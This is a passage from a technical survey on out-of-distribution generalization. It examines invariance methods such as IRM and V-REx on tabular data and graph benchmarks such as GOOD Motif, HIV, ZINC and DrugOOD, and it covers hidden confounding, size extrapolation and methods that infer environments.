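| 5 | 3.11 | 1 | 0.5 | 27 |

The rule based on both causes has the same error everywhere, but that error is high because the rule doesn't use the information the symptoms carry about $U_Y$. The full rule has lower error until $t$ reaches 2.45, which is more than one standard deviation of the symptom in the training data. At $t=2$ its error has more than doubled but is still lower than that of the causal rule. Using only stable relations reduces error only if the shift adds more error than the discarded information would have removed.

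The best rule under a large shift also uses $X_4$, a symptom whose relation to the disease has not changed. But if the training environments differ only in $X_1$, nothing in them distinguishes $X_4$ from $X_3$, and IRM and V-REx both select the rule with all four features.

Nastl and Hardt's simulations are consistent with this. They shifted the label, its causes, its effects or hidden common causes by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The full feature set predicted better than the causal features except when only the effects of the label shifted, and even then it did worse only if the shift was strong. They also say that if environments are only reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is best in all. This holds when the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift) or when the inputs determine the label, but the best classifier can change if the weights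 also depend on a noisy label.

A change of policy can produce a much larger shift. Nastl and Hardt cite a model built to predict deaths from pneumonia and so decide which patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often in the training data because hospitals sent them to intensive care. They would not receive that treatment at home, so a model that uses asthma as a sign of low risk could dangerously underestimate their risk.

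### Whether the chosen features were the right ones

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that the study did not test what causal theory predicts. They looked at three tasks on which the full feature set had its largest lead. Many of the features classified as causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest changes in their relation to the target, while for many other features this relation changed little or not at all. A model that uses all the features benefits from those stable ones, so its success is unsurprising.

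In theory, a predictor is guaranteed to be stable only if it uses *all* the causes. In the last column of the table, a rule based only on the cause $X_1$ has an error of 6 at $t=2$, because the omitted cause $X_2$ has also shifted. Invariant causal prediction would return this rule if the training environments differed only in $X_1$. Surveys rarely record every cause of a person's income, so a predictor based on a correct but incomplete list of causes can be less stable than one that also uses symptoms.

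One example from Machlanski and colleagues has a simpler explanation. In the public health insurance task, the environments are people with and without a disability, and vision difficulty is one of the unstable "causal" features. Nobody in the group without a disability has a recorded vision difficulty, so that group's data contain no information about its effect. A better list of causes would not fill this gap in the range of the inputs.

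They also ran a small simulation in which the relation between a group of non-causal features and the label either stays the same or reverses. The full model does better when the relation stays the same, and the causal model does better when it reverses. This confirms the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the correlations must reverse or weaken enough for the causal model to do better, but it cannot show how often real shifts are that strong.

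The objection defends the theory but makes it less useful in practice. Measuring stability in the held-out environment can explain why a feature set failed, but those measurements aren't available when someone has to choose features beforehand. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these, without disputing the theory itself, and Machlanski and colleagues give reasons to agree.

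### Hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded variable $U$ affects both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. When the distribution of $U$ changes, the relation between the recorded features and the label changes even though every underlying mechanism stays the same, as with the panels of people answering moral questions in the first section.

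A model trained on pooled data can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose $U$ has the value 0, 4 or 8 in three equally large training environments, and

$$X=U+\text{noise of variance 1},\qquad Y=X-2U .$$

Within each environment, $Y$ rises by 1 for each unit of $X$. Across environments, higher values of $X$ go with lower values of $Y$, and a regression on the pooled data has a slope of $-0.83$. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO learned much the same wrong relation as ordinary regression.

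The average of $X$ in an environment reveals $U$, so the rule "$X$ minus twice the local average" is right in all three environments. The rule also works in a new environment where $U$ is 12, given enough unlabelled data to estimate the average. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, adding such summary statistics recovered the correct direction, and adding a feature related to $U$ improved the predictions further. This may explain why non-causal features are useful. For example, the survey year does not cause unemployment, but it may stand in for the state of the economy.

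Their general theory is less convincing. It splits the information that a prediction $\hat Y$ carries about the label into parts. Writing $I$ for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), $\Phi$ for the representation and $E$ for the environment,

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\Phi;Y\mid E)-I(\Phi;Y\mid\hat Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)+I(\Phi;E)-I(Y;E\mid\Phi)-I(\Phi;E\mid Y)\big].$$

Reddy and colleagues state that the bracket is zero when a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$ and the influence between $X$ and $Y$ runs in one direction. If so, the best strategy would be to learn as much as possible *within* each environment. But if $U$, $X$ and $Y$ are all 0 in one environment and all 1 in another equally common one, $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly across the two environments, carrying one bit of information about it, but carries none within either one. The bracket is then 2, not 0.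 Learning relations specific to an environment can help, as in the regression above, but the theorem doesn't show that it is always the best strategy.

The evidence for hidden confounding in real tabular data is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues estimate that the features, the label and the relation between them all shift in eight data sets, and treat this as a sign of hidden confounding. But a state that changes its eligibility rules could produce the same pattern without any hidden common cause. Some of the estimates also can't be right as they stand. The estimated change in the relation, $I(Y;E\mid X)$, is about 2 for seven of the data sets, but it cannot exceed one bit when the label is yes-or-no. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation, but these measurements do not show how much of the result it accounts for.

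### A few labels from the new place

If the trade-off depends on how far the symptom has shifted, a few labelled cases from the new environment may settle it. The earlier result of Kostin and colleagues on choosing among candidate models, each trained on old data with a different feature set, comes from a method that uses the new labels in two steps:

1. Fit a regression to half of the new labelled data alone, and discard every candidate that differs from it by more than its likely error. If none survives, use this regression.
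2. On the other half, form a weighted combination of the surviving candidates, discard those too far from it, and repeat.

With $d$ features, $n$ new labels and unlimited old data, the excess error over the best linear rule for the new environment is at most of the order of $d/n$. The new labels alone would achieve the same bound, so adding the old data cannot do serious harm. The error falls to that of the best candidate if this candidate is accurate enough and $n$ is at least of the order given earlier, $\log(\text{number of candidates})/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is its margin over the other candidates. The number of candidates includes only those that survive the first step.

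The method also needs at least roughly $d\log d$ labels, but this minimum does not grow with the accuracy required. Ignoring constants, with 20 features and a target excess error of 0.01, regression on the new labels alone needs about 2,000 labels, while the method needs about 60 if it has a good candidate and clear margins.

The lower bound applies to two candidates whose errors differ by $\Delta$. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ new labels, in some cases any method that must pick one of them picks the worse one with at least a fixed probability. A method that may combine or ignore them still has an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$ with a fixed probability.

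In the disease example, the full rule and the best invariant rule differ by 2.6 at $t=5$, so a few labels are enough to tell which is better. At $t=1.5$ they differ by only 0.08, and $1/\Delta$ is 12, so more labels are needed. In simulations with four new labels, the method did well for small shifts, where it chose the full rule, and for large ones, where it chose the invariant rule. For medium shifts it did worse than the invariant rule, especially when the list of candidates was long. With eight labels, this gap was much smaller.

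Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidate feature subsets. Without any, all $2^d$ subsets are candidates, and the logarithm of that number is $0.69\,d$. The required margin is then of the same order as the error of a regression on the new labels alone, unless the first step removes most of the candidates.

Kostin and colleagues present two experiments on real data to support the theory. The first uses sensor readings from a light tunnel, an optical device that researchers can modify in controlled ways, with three old environments and one new one. The candidate feature sets are those that were invariant across the old environments. The second experiment predicts the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set for the gene data, probably because many causes are unrecorded, so the researchers used all 512 subsets of the nine genes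 as candidates. Any gain in the gene experiment therefore comes from choosing well among many old models and is not evidence that causal knowledge helps.

### Keeping only part of the relation fixed

Labels from the new environment may be unavailable, and the relation between the causes and the label may itself have changed. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a middle course for this case. They require only that the probability of a label have the form

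$$P(Y^e=y\mid X^e=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big),$$

where $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment and $\psi^e$ may change but can be estimated without labels.

Suppose that, among patients aged 60, those with an infection have an average temperature of 39 °C and those without it 37 °C, in every hospital. The infection rate in this age group differs between hospitals, so a model that predicts infection from age alone fails in a new one. If the average temperature of all 60-year-old patients in the new hospital is 37.5 °C, a quarter of them must be infected, because

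$$\frac{37.5-37}{39-37}=0.25 .$$

The two fixed averages come from labelled data in the old hospitals, and the overall average comes from unlabelled patients in the new hospital. Temperature is an effect of the infection, so a model restricted to causes would have left out the feature that makes this correction possible.

Goddard and Xiang give conditions on the causal structure under which such a separation exists, and an algorithm that searches for suitable features. In simulations and on light-tunnel data, the algorithm consistently outperformed the standard and invariant methods they compared it with. The approach still depends on an assumption about the new environment. For example, if the thermometers there read half a degree too high, the estimated infection rate doubles to 50%. The two averages must also be far apart. If they differed by only 0.2 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in the overall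 average would change the estimated rate by 50 percentage points.

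## Graphs of unseen size and molecules with unseen scaffolds

Many of the test inputs in the tabular studies resembled the training data, because people in a new state are mostly similar to people in the old ones. Graphs allow a stricter test, because a researcher can train a model on small graphs and test it only on large ones. Gui and colleagues included such tests in GOOD, a collection of graph tasks with 11 data sets split in 51 ways and results for ten training methods.

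To divide real molecules by size, they sort them by number of atoms, cut the sorted list into groups, and assign whole groups to the training, validation or test data. They divide molecules by scaffold in the same way. They class these divisions as covariate shift because they assume that neither size nor scaffold determines the label. Three of the data sets matter most here:

- **Motif** consists of artificial graphs. Each joins a base (a wheel, tree, ladder, star or path) to a motif (a house, cycle or crane), and the motif alone determines the label. Guessing is right a third of the time.
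- **HIV** consists of molecules, and the task is to predict whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating.
- **ZINC** consists of molecules with up to 38 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and the task is to predict a solubility score.

*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* gives the number of nodes in two of the size splits.

| Size split | Training | Validation | Test |
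|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 6–45 | 20–75 | 68–155 |
| HIV | 17–222 | 15–16 | 2–14 |

The two shifts run in opposite directions. On Motif the test graphs are larger than any training graph, and on HIV they are smaller.

Gui and colleagues report these results for ERM. ROC-AUC is the AUC defined earlier, here in percent, so guessing scores 50.

| Task | Measure | Familiar environments | Unseen environment |
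|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, size | accuracy | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| Motif, base | accuracy | 92.6 | 68.7 |
| HIV, size | ROC-AUC | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| HIV, scaffold | ROC-AUC | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| ZINC, size | mean absolute error | 0.120 | 0.243 |
| ZINC, scaffold | mean absolute error | 0.122 | 0.200 |

On all three data sets, performance drops more with an unseen size than with an unseen base or scaffold. This is probably because a new scaffold is often a new arrangement of familiar rings and bonds, so a network that works from small neighbourhoods has already been trained on most of the pieces.

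### Why the output drifts as graphs grow

A graph neural network accepts graphs of any size, but its output can change with size even if it has found the right motif. Suppose a graph has a five-node house motif on a 20-node base, and each house node contributes 1 to the evidence for "house" while each base node contributes 0.05. If the network adds the contributions, the total is 6, but a 120-node base with no house also totals 6. If the network averages them instead, the score of a graph with a house falls from 0.24 on the 20-node base to 0.09 on the 120-node base. With either method, a threshold that works for small graphs can misclassify large ones.

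The problem appears even in the simple task of counting a graph's edges, which a network with one layer can do exactly for every size. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training such a network on graphs with too little variety leads, with probability 1, to weights that fail on other sizes. A small example explains the result. Let the network compute

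$$\sum_v (a+c\,d_v)=a\,n+2c\,m,$$

where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$, $n$ the number of nodes and $m$ the number of edges. The correct weights are $a=0$ and $c=\tfrac12$. Now suppose that every training graph is a ring, so that $n=m$. Any weights with $a+2c=1$ then give the right answer in training. Gradient descent from a random start stops at the nearest such pair, which is almost never the correct one. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is $a=0.2$ and $c=0.4$. In a graph of 100 nodes with 20 neighbours each, it counts 820 edges where there are 1,000. The pair $a=1$ and $c=0$, which counts nodes, gives 100.

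The errors come from neighbourhoods unlike those in training, so longer rings would cause none. In many kinds of network, however, larger graphs also have denser neighbourhoods. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* therefore concentrates on small and large graphs whose local structures differ strongly. It also shows that the correct weights are not, in general, the smallest ones that fit the training data, so standard penalties on large weights do not lead to them.

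Invariance penalties do not lead to the correct weights either. If rings of 6, 10 and 20 nodes serve as three training environments, every pair of weights with $a+2c=1$ has zero error in all three, so it satisfies the IRM constraint and has zero V-REx penalty. Adding graphs with three neighbours per node would determine the weights, but then ERM would find them too.

Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, observed a drift of this kind on Motif. They computed the energy score,

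$$E=-\log\sum_i e^{S_i},$$

where $S_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. Class scores of 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of −5.0, and scores of 1, 0 and 0 give −1.6, so a higher energy usually means a less confident network. The energy rose steadily from the training sizes to the validation sizes and again to the test sizes. It is only a rough sign of error, because adding the same number to all class scores changes the energy but not the prediction.

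### What the penalties achieve on new sizes and scaffolds

*Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 existing methods, including CIGA, a graph method that searches for the invariant subgraph, on these tasks.

| Task | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, size | 51.7 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Motif, base | 68.7 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 45.6 |
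| HIV, size | 59.9 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 62.6 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

Averaged over three runs, IRM and V-REx stay within three points of ERM on every task. Their small gains on Motif size may be due to chance, since the standard deviations there are 2.3 points for ERM, 4.1 for IRM and 3.4 for V-REx. Gui and colleagues report that all three methods reach about 92% on Motif graphs of familiar sizes. If a network does equally well in every training size range, the penalties have little to correct.

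Li and colleagues also used two size splits from earlier work by Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro (2021), one of proteins and one of molecules. The scores are Matthews correlations, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On the proteins, ERM scored 0.15, IRM 0.06, V-REx 0.14 and CIGA 0.30. On the molecules, ERM scored 0.16, IRM 0.11, V-REx 0.22 and CIGA 0.23. CIGA's gain over ERM on the proteins is the only large one.

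In GOOD's *concept* splits, the correlation of size or scaffold with the label changes at test, which should suit the penalties better. But on the HIV concept split for size, Gui and colleagues report a higher score for ERM (63.3) than for IRM (59.9) or V-REx (60.2). On the Motif concept split for size, the three methods scored within a point of one another. IRM's clearest success was on sentences that GOOD represents as grammar trees, where length correlates with sentiment in training. It scored 77.5%, compared with 72.4% for ERM.

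This may be partly because Gui and colleagues deliberately gave the training environments in the concept splits similar correlations. In the concept split for Motif bases, each motif appears with one particular base 99%, 97% or 95% of the time, depending on the environment. As in the coloured-digit task, differences this small would produce only a weak IRMv1 penalty.

Results on other molecular data are mixed. In *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025) used DrugOOD, a drug discovery benchmark with two measures of a molecule's effect, IC50 and EC50. The table shows how many points each penalty gained or lost relative to ERM.

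| New environment | IRM, IC50 | V-REx, IC50 | IRM, EC50 | V-REx, EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | −0.3 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Size | +1.5 | −0.4 | −6.0 | +0.7 |
| Assay | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +4.6 |

An assay is the laboratory procedure that produced the measurement. Only for new assays do both penalties improve on ERM for both measures.

### A large failure in regression

The results so far are for classification. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences on ZINC, where the label is a number. The table shows mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

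| Method | Familiar sizes | Unseen sizes | Unseen scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.122 | 0.233 | 0.166 |
| IRM | 0.122 | 0.584 | 0.231 |
| V-REx | 0.184 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| CIGA | 0.150 | 0.610 | 0.299 |

IRM is as accurate as ERM on familiar sizes, but its error is two and a half times ERM's on unseen sizes. A check on held-out training data would therefore not reveal the problem. However, Gui and colleagues report errors of 0.240 for IRM and 0.243 for ERM on the same size split, so IRM does not always fail on this task.

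The penalty weight may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues gave all methods the same settings where they could, to make the comparison fair, but a weight that suits one data set can be far too strong for another. With squared loss, making all labels ten times as large multiplies the loss by 100 and the IRMv1 penalty by 10,000, so the same $\lambda$ makes the penalty count 100 times as much relative to the loss.

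The tests on chemical reactions fit this explanation. On one set, ERM had an error of 3.8 for reactions with familiar numbers of atoms and 4.4 for larger ones, while IRM had errors of 17.5 and 17.4. Because IRM did just as badly on reactions of familiar size, its high error on larger ones reflects a failure to fit the data rather than the change in size.

Yin and colleagues also question the assumption that the environmental part of a molecule carries no information about the label. A molecule's weight, for example, correlates strongly with toxicity but does not cause it. Their method also uses the environmental part to predict the label, through a separate output, and reaches an error of 0.148 on graphs of unseen sizes.

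### How much the baselines differ between papers

Published accuracies on the Motif size split disagree, as the results for IRM on ZINC do, and they differ by more than most of the improvements that papers claim. The last row of the table comes from *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025), which used a different network.

| Source | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CIGA |
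|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.4 | 52.7 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 51.7 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | 46.6 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 51.9 |
| Niv and Rabin | 37.2 | 35.9 | 37.0 | – |

V-REx beats ERM by 9.2 points in Shen and colleagues' results, 2.7 in Li and colleagues' and 0.9 in Gui and colleagues'. Most of this variation comes from the scores for ERM, the method with the fewest settings to tune. The results for CIGA on unseen bases vary even more. Li and colleagues report 45.6%, 23 points below ERM, while Shen and colleagues report 67.8%, 7 points above it.

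Scores vary less between papers on the HIV size split than on Motif. The scores of these methods differ by no more than a point, except for CIGA's, which range from 59.6 to 62.6. The finding that IRM and V-REx do not help on this split is therefore firmer than any ranking on Motif.

### Splicing graphs to reach new sizes

Li and colleagues take a different approach and create training graphs outside the original range. Their method, *G-Splice*, works as follows:

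1. Compare training graphs that have the same label but come from different environments. The largest part they share should be the part that determines the label. Graphs from the same environment with different labels reveal the environmental part in the same way. Two networks learn to extract these parts.
2. Choose the pieces of a new graph. They can be one label-determining part alone, that part with several environmental parts, or several whole graphs.
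3. Join the pieces. One network predicts how many connecting edges to add, and another generates the edges and their attributes, such as bond types. The method adds no new nodes.
4. Label the new graph with the average label of those pieces that contain a label-determining part.
5. Train on the original and the new graphs together, treating the new ones as up to three additional environments. A penalty like that of V-REx, applied across all the environments, is optional.

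Joining three Motif graphs of 45 nodes each gives a graph of 135 nodes, which is within the test range of 68 to 155. If all three contain a house, the joined graph is also labeled "house". Keeping only the part of a graph that determines its label gives a smaller graph.

Accuracy on the Motif size split rises from 51.7% with ERM to 86.5%, which closes about 86% of the gap between ERM's accuracy on unseen and familiar sizes. On the HIV size split, G-Splice scores 64.5 without the penalty and 65.6 with it, closing only 19% and 24% of the gap. On unseen scaffolds, it scores 72.8 without the penalty and 73.3 with it, compared with 69.6 for ERM.

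The result on HIV may be weaker partly because the test molecules are smaller than those in training, while joining whole molecules produces larger ones. Only the extracted parts can provide smaller examples, and they help only if the extraction is correct. In Motif, every label also corresponds to a definite shape that the network can find. It is less clear that a single fragment determines whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating.

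The labels of the new graphs rest on an assumption that Li and colleagues call *causal additivity*. If a graph contains the label-determining parts of two others, with labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, its own label must be

$$y_3=a\,y_1+(1-a)\,y_2,\qquad 0<a<1,$$

whatever environmental parts it also contains. They prove that the generated labels are correct if this holds, and consider it valid for a wide range of classification tasks. For Motif it is a harmless convention, since a test graph never contains two motifs. For molecules it is a claim about chemistry. Joining an active molecule to an inactive one may leave the activity intact or destroy it, and a label halfway between would then be wrong either way.

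G-Splice extrapolates in that it builds larger graphs without using any test graphs. The network trained on these graphs no longer has to extrapolate in size, because its training data now include graphs of the test sizes. The researcher has supplied the missing environment by deciding that size will change and that it does not affect the label. The validation data also help, because Li and colleagues use them to choose the kinds of new graph and the number of pieces, and the Motif validation data include graphs of up to 75 nodes.

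The results in *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* suggest how much it matters for generated training graphs to reach the test sizes. Its diffusion method, like G-Splice, generates new training graphs, but the settings tried on Motif enlarge them by only about one to five nodes, far short of the test range. The method's accuracy on the Motif size split is 60.8%, 26 points below that of G-Splice. On the HIV size split, where its settings shrink molecules by ten to fifty atoms, it scores 66.5, slightly more than G-Splice. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

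Once the new environments exist, the invariance penalty adds little, changing G-Splice's score by −1.5 points on Motif size and +1.1 on HIV size. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' argument that ERM should do about as well as IRM when the training environments cover the possible ones.

Coverage has to include every feature that changes at test. Li and colleagues built a version of Motif in which the test graphs have both new sizes and new node colours. No existing method scored above 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. G-Splice combined with a similar extrapolation of node features reached 75.1%.

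### Whether the architecture matters more than the penalty

Niv and Rabin kept the original training graphs and changed the network, comparing three designs. In vGIN, nodes exchange information with their neighbours and with an extra "virtual" node that connects to all the others. A graph transformer uses *attention*: every node combines information from all nodes, with weights that the network computes from the nodes' features. GPS combines neighbour exchange and attention in each layer. The table shows accuracy on the Motif size split.

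| Training method | vGIN | Attention only | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.2 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| IRM | 35.9 | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| V-REx | 37.0 | 87.1 | 65.1 |

Replacing vGIN with either of the other designs raises ERM's accuracy by 47 to 51 points. IRM lowers accuracy slightly for every design, and V-REx lowers it by 19 points for GPS. With attention alone, ERM does about as well as G-Splice and uses no generated graphs.

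The weak baseline exaggerates the difference. Gui and colleagues had left out the virtual node on Motif because it interfered with training, and their simpler network reached 51.7% with ERM. The gain over that figure is 33 to 37 points, still much more than any penalty achieved.

The advantage of GPS over vGIN is less certain on sentences. GOOD's length split trains on sentences of one to seven words and tests on sentences of 15 to 56. Niv and Rabin report 69.6% for vGIN and 80.9% for GPS, both trained with ERM. Gui and colleagues use the same type of network as vGIN and report 77.8% when they select the model on short sentences, as Niv and Rabin did, and 81.3% when they select it on sentences of intermediate length. The GPS result is about three points above the first of these figures and slightly below the second.

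Attention may not be the cause of the large gain on Motif either. The attention-only design does not use the edges, so all its information about a graph's shape comes from *random-walk encodings*, extra node features that Niv and Rabin add. Such encodings usually record how likely a random walk is to return to its starting node after a given number of steps. A walk from the roof of a house returns after three steps with probability 1/9, whether the base has 20 nodes or 120, provided the base joins the house at the bottom. On a tree the probability is zero, because a walk cannot return in an odd number of steps.

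If these features identify the motif, the network receives similar information from large and small graphs, which partly restores the support overlap that the size split removed. Separating the two explanations would require giving vGIN the same encodings. Results on the graph version of the coloured digits, tested on a colour absent from training, are also evidence against attention as a general remedy. With ERM, the attention-only design scored 23.4%, vGIN 28.7% and GPS 87.0%.

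Fine-tuning can also improve on the penalties without a new architecture. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary graph neural network on artificially shifted versions of its own internal representations, without using environment labels. They report a gain over ERM of up to 24.5% on the Motif size split, while V-REx was only one point above ERM in their comparison. Their gains on molecules were smaller, at up to 12.7%. Niv and Rabin tested no molecules, so it remains unknown whether graph transformers would help on the HIV size split, where even G-Splice recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

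## Graph methods that infer or generate their own environments

IRM and V-REx compare environments, so they need labels showing which environment each training graph came from. Many graph data sets lack these labels because dividing graphs into meaningful environments can take expert knowledge. According to *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), researchers usually treat the environments as hidden factors, then either alter graphs at random or model the hidden environments and generate examples from them.

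### Splitting each graph and varying the rest

Many of these methods first split each graph into a part that should determine the label and a remainder. They then use differences between the remainders in place of recorded environments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with a method called GIL:

1. A graph neural network scores every edge. A fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores, forms the estimated invariant subgraph, and the other edges form the remainder.
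2. A second network turns each remainder into a list of numbers. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts these lists into groups, and each group serves as an environment.
3. A classifier predicts the label from the estimated invariant subgraph alone. Its objective is the average risk plus a penalty on differences between the groups in the gradient of the risk.

All three parts are trained together, so a better split should produce better groups, which should in turn improve the split. A bad split can also reinforce itself by producing bad groups.

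Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GIL on artificial graphs like those in Motif, where each motif usually came with a particular base. When the matching base appeared 80% of the time in training and at random in the test, GIL reached 51.2% accuracy and ERM 37.8%. When the bases were random in training too, GIL reached 55.4% and ERM 53.6%, so the misleading correlation lowered GIL's accuracy by about 4 points and ERM's by about 16. On HIV molecules with new scaffolds, GIL scored 79.1 and ERM 76.2.

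Two other methods, DIR and GREA, create new graphs by joining the estimated invariant part of one graph to the remainder of another and keeping the first graph's label. If the split is right, the remainders in the new graphs carry no information about the label, and the model has to use the motif. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, calculate what happens if the split is reversed. Suppose the motif matches the label 75% of the time and the base 85%. A method that mistakes the base for the invariant part keeps each base with its label and attaches random motifs. The base still matches the label in 85% of the new graphs, but the motif matches it in only 50%, so training on them strengthens the error.

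*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIGA, which relies on the variety already present among graphs with the same label instead of inferring or generating environments. CIGA extracts a part of each graph, and its training objective makes these parts similar for graphs with the same label and dissimilar for graphs with different labels. The method assumes that the invariant part varies no more than the rest of the graph among graphs with the same label. If most graphs labelled "house" have a wheel as their base, and the wheel is a more reliable sign of the label than the house, CIGA extracts the wheel because it is what these graphs have in common.

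CIGA's second version, which does not need to know the size of the invariant part, reached 63.4% on artificial graphs with a strong misleading correlation, compared with 49.6% for ERM. On three DrugOOD tasks, it scored about one point higher than ERM. A network trained on randomly shuffled data, which included the test environments, scored 14 to 19 points higher than ERM on the same tasks. The comparison with IRM and V-REx is less informative because Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave those methods random, and therefore uninformative, environments.

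### Two worlds with the same training data

Inferring environments from graphs and labels alone cannot work in general. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove this with a version of the two-bit model of Colored MNIST in which each graph consists of a motif and a base, and each piece indicates one of two labels. The training data come from two equally large sources, but each graph's source is unrecorded. The table shows how often each piece matches the label in two possible worlds.

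| World and source | Motif | Base |
|---|---|---|
| World A, first source | 80% | 90% |
| World A, second source | 80% | 70% |
| World B, first source | 90% | 80% |
| World B, second source | 70% | 80% |

The motif is invariant in world A, and the base is invariant in world B. Within each source, whether the motif matches the label is independent of whether the base does, given the label. When the sources are pooled in either world, both pieces match the label in 64% of the graphs, only the motif matches in 16%, only the base in 16%, and neither in 4%. The two worlds therefore produce identical training data, so a learning algorithm must treat them alike.

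Suppose that in a new environment the unstable piece matches the label only 10% of the time. A model that follows the motif is then right 80% of the time in world A and 10% in world B. For a model that follows the base, these rates are swapped. A model that follows the pieces when they agree and guesses when they disagree is right 45% of the time in both worlds, which is worse than guessing every time. More graphs from the same sources would not show which piece matches the label at a constant rate, but a record of each graph's source would.

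The example also shows why clustering the remainders, as GIL does, may not produce useful environments. Suppose the clustering works perfectly in world A and puts each kind of base in its own group. Among graphs whose motif indicates a given label, that label is correct 94% of the time in the group whose base indicates the same label and 50% of the time in the other group. The motif now looks unstable, although its relation to the label is the same in both true sources. This problem did not arise in GIL's own artificial test because the motif completely determined the label.

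Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already proved a corresponding result for non-graph data in *ZIN*. In their example, as in Colored MNIST, a digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in the pooled data and its colour 85%. These data could come either from two environments where shape is invariant and colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, or from two where colour is invariant and shape matches 80% and 70% of the time. They built both versions and tested several methods, including EIIL, which infers environments using a model trained by ERM. The table gives test accuracy.

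| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does as well as IRM on the original Colored MNIST task because it correctly assumes that the ERM model has learned the unstable feature. When colour is the invariant feature, that assumption is wrong and EIIL discards the better predictor. Success on Colored MNIST therefore does not show that a method can find environments by itself.

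Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to environments using an additional variable, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the invariance penalty, while the model learns to reduce it. They derive conditions on the variable under which the method finds the invariant features, and in their experiments ZIN performed about as well as IRM with the true environments.

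### Two assumptions and an assistant model

Chen, Bian and colleagues object that such additional information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs. They look instead for the weakest assumptions that would make learning possible without it, and propose two:

- *Variation sufficiency* requires the relation between each unstable piece and the label to differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant piece keeps its relation. A base with the same rate everywhere in training would violate this, like the ear tags on the cows.
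- *Variation consistency* requires the same piece to be the stronger clue in every training environment. The two worlds above violate this, because the unstable piece is stronger than the invariant one in the first source and weaker in the second.

Their method, GALA, first trains an assistant model by ERM and divides the training graphs according to whether the assistant labels them correctly. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. Suppose the motif matches the label 70% of the time and the base matches it 90% of the time. A fully trained assistant predicts from the base, so the base matches the label in every graph the assistant labels correctly and in none of the others. The motif matches the label in 70% of the graphs in each group, so GALA extracts the motif.

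The main experiment used graphs with three classes and varied the strength of the two pieces. The "Subgraph ERM" network extracts a subgraph, as the graph-specific methods do, but trains with ERM alone.

| Invariant / unstable piece | ERM | Subgraph ERM | GIL | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 75.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
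| 0.8 / 0.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.7 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

When the invariant piece is stronger, the subgraph methods in the table are within about a point of one another. GIL and subgraph ERM both gain 6 to 7 points over ERM, so GIL's gain comes from the architecture and the inferred environments add nothing. When the unstable piece is stronger, GIL and CIGA fall close to ERM or below it, and only GALA stays above 70%.

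On six DrugOOD tasks, GALA improved on ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points. GREA, which generates environments, scored below ERM on all six tasks, and GIL scored below it on four. These gaps are small compared with those on the artificial data, and several are within the variation between runs.

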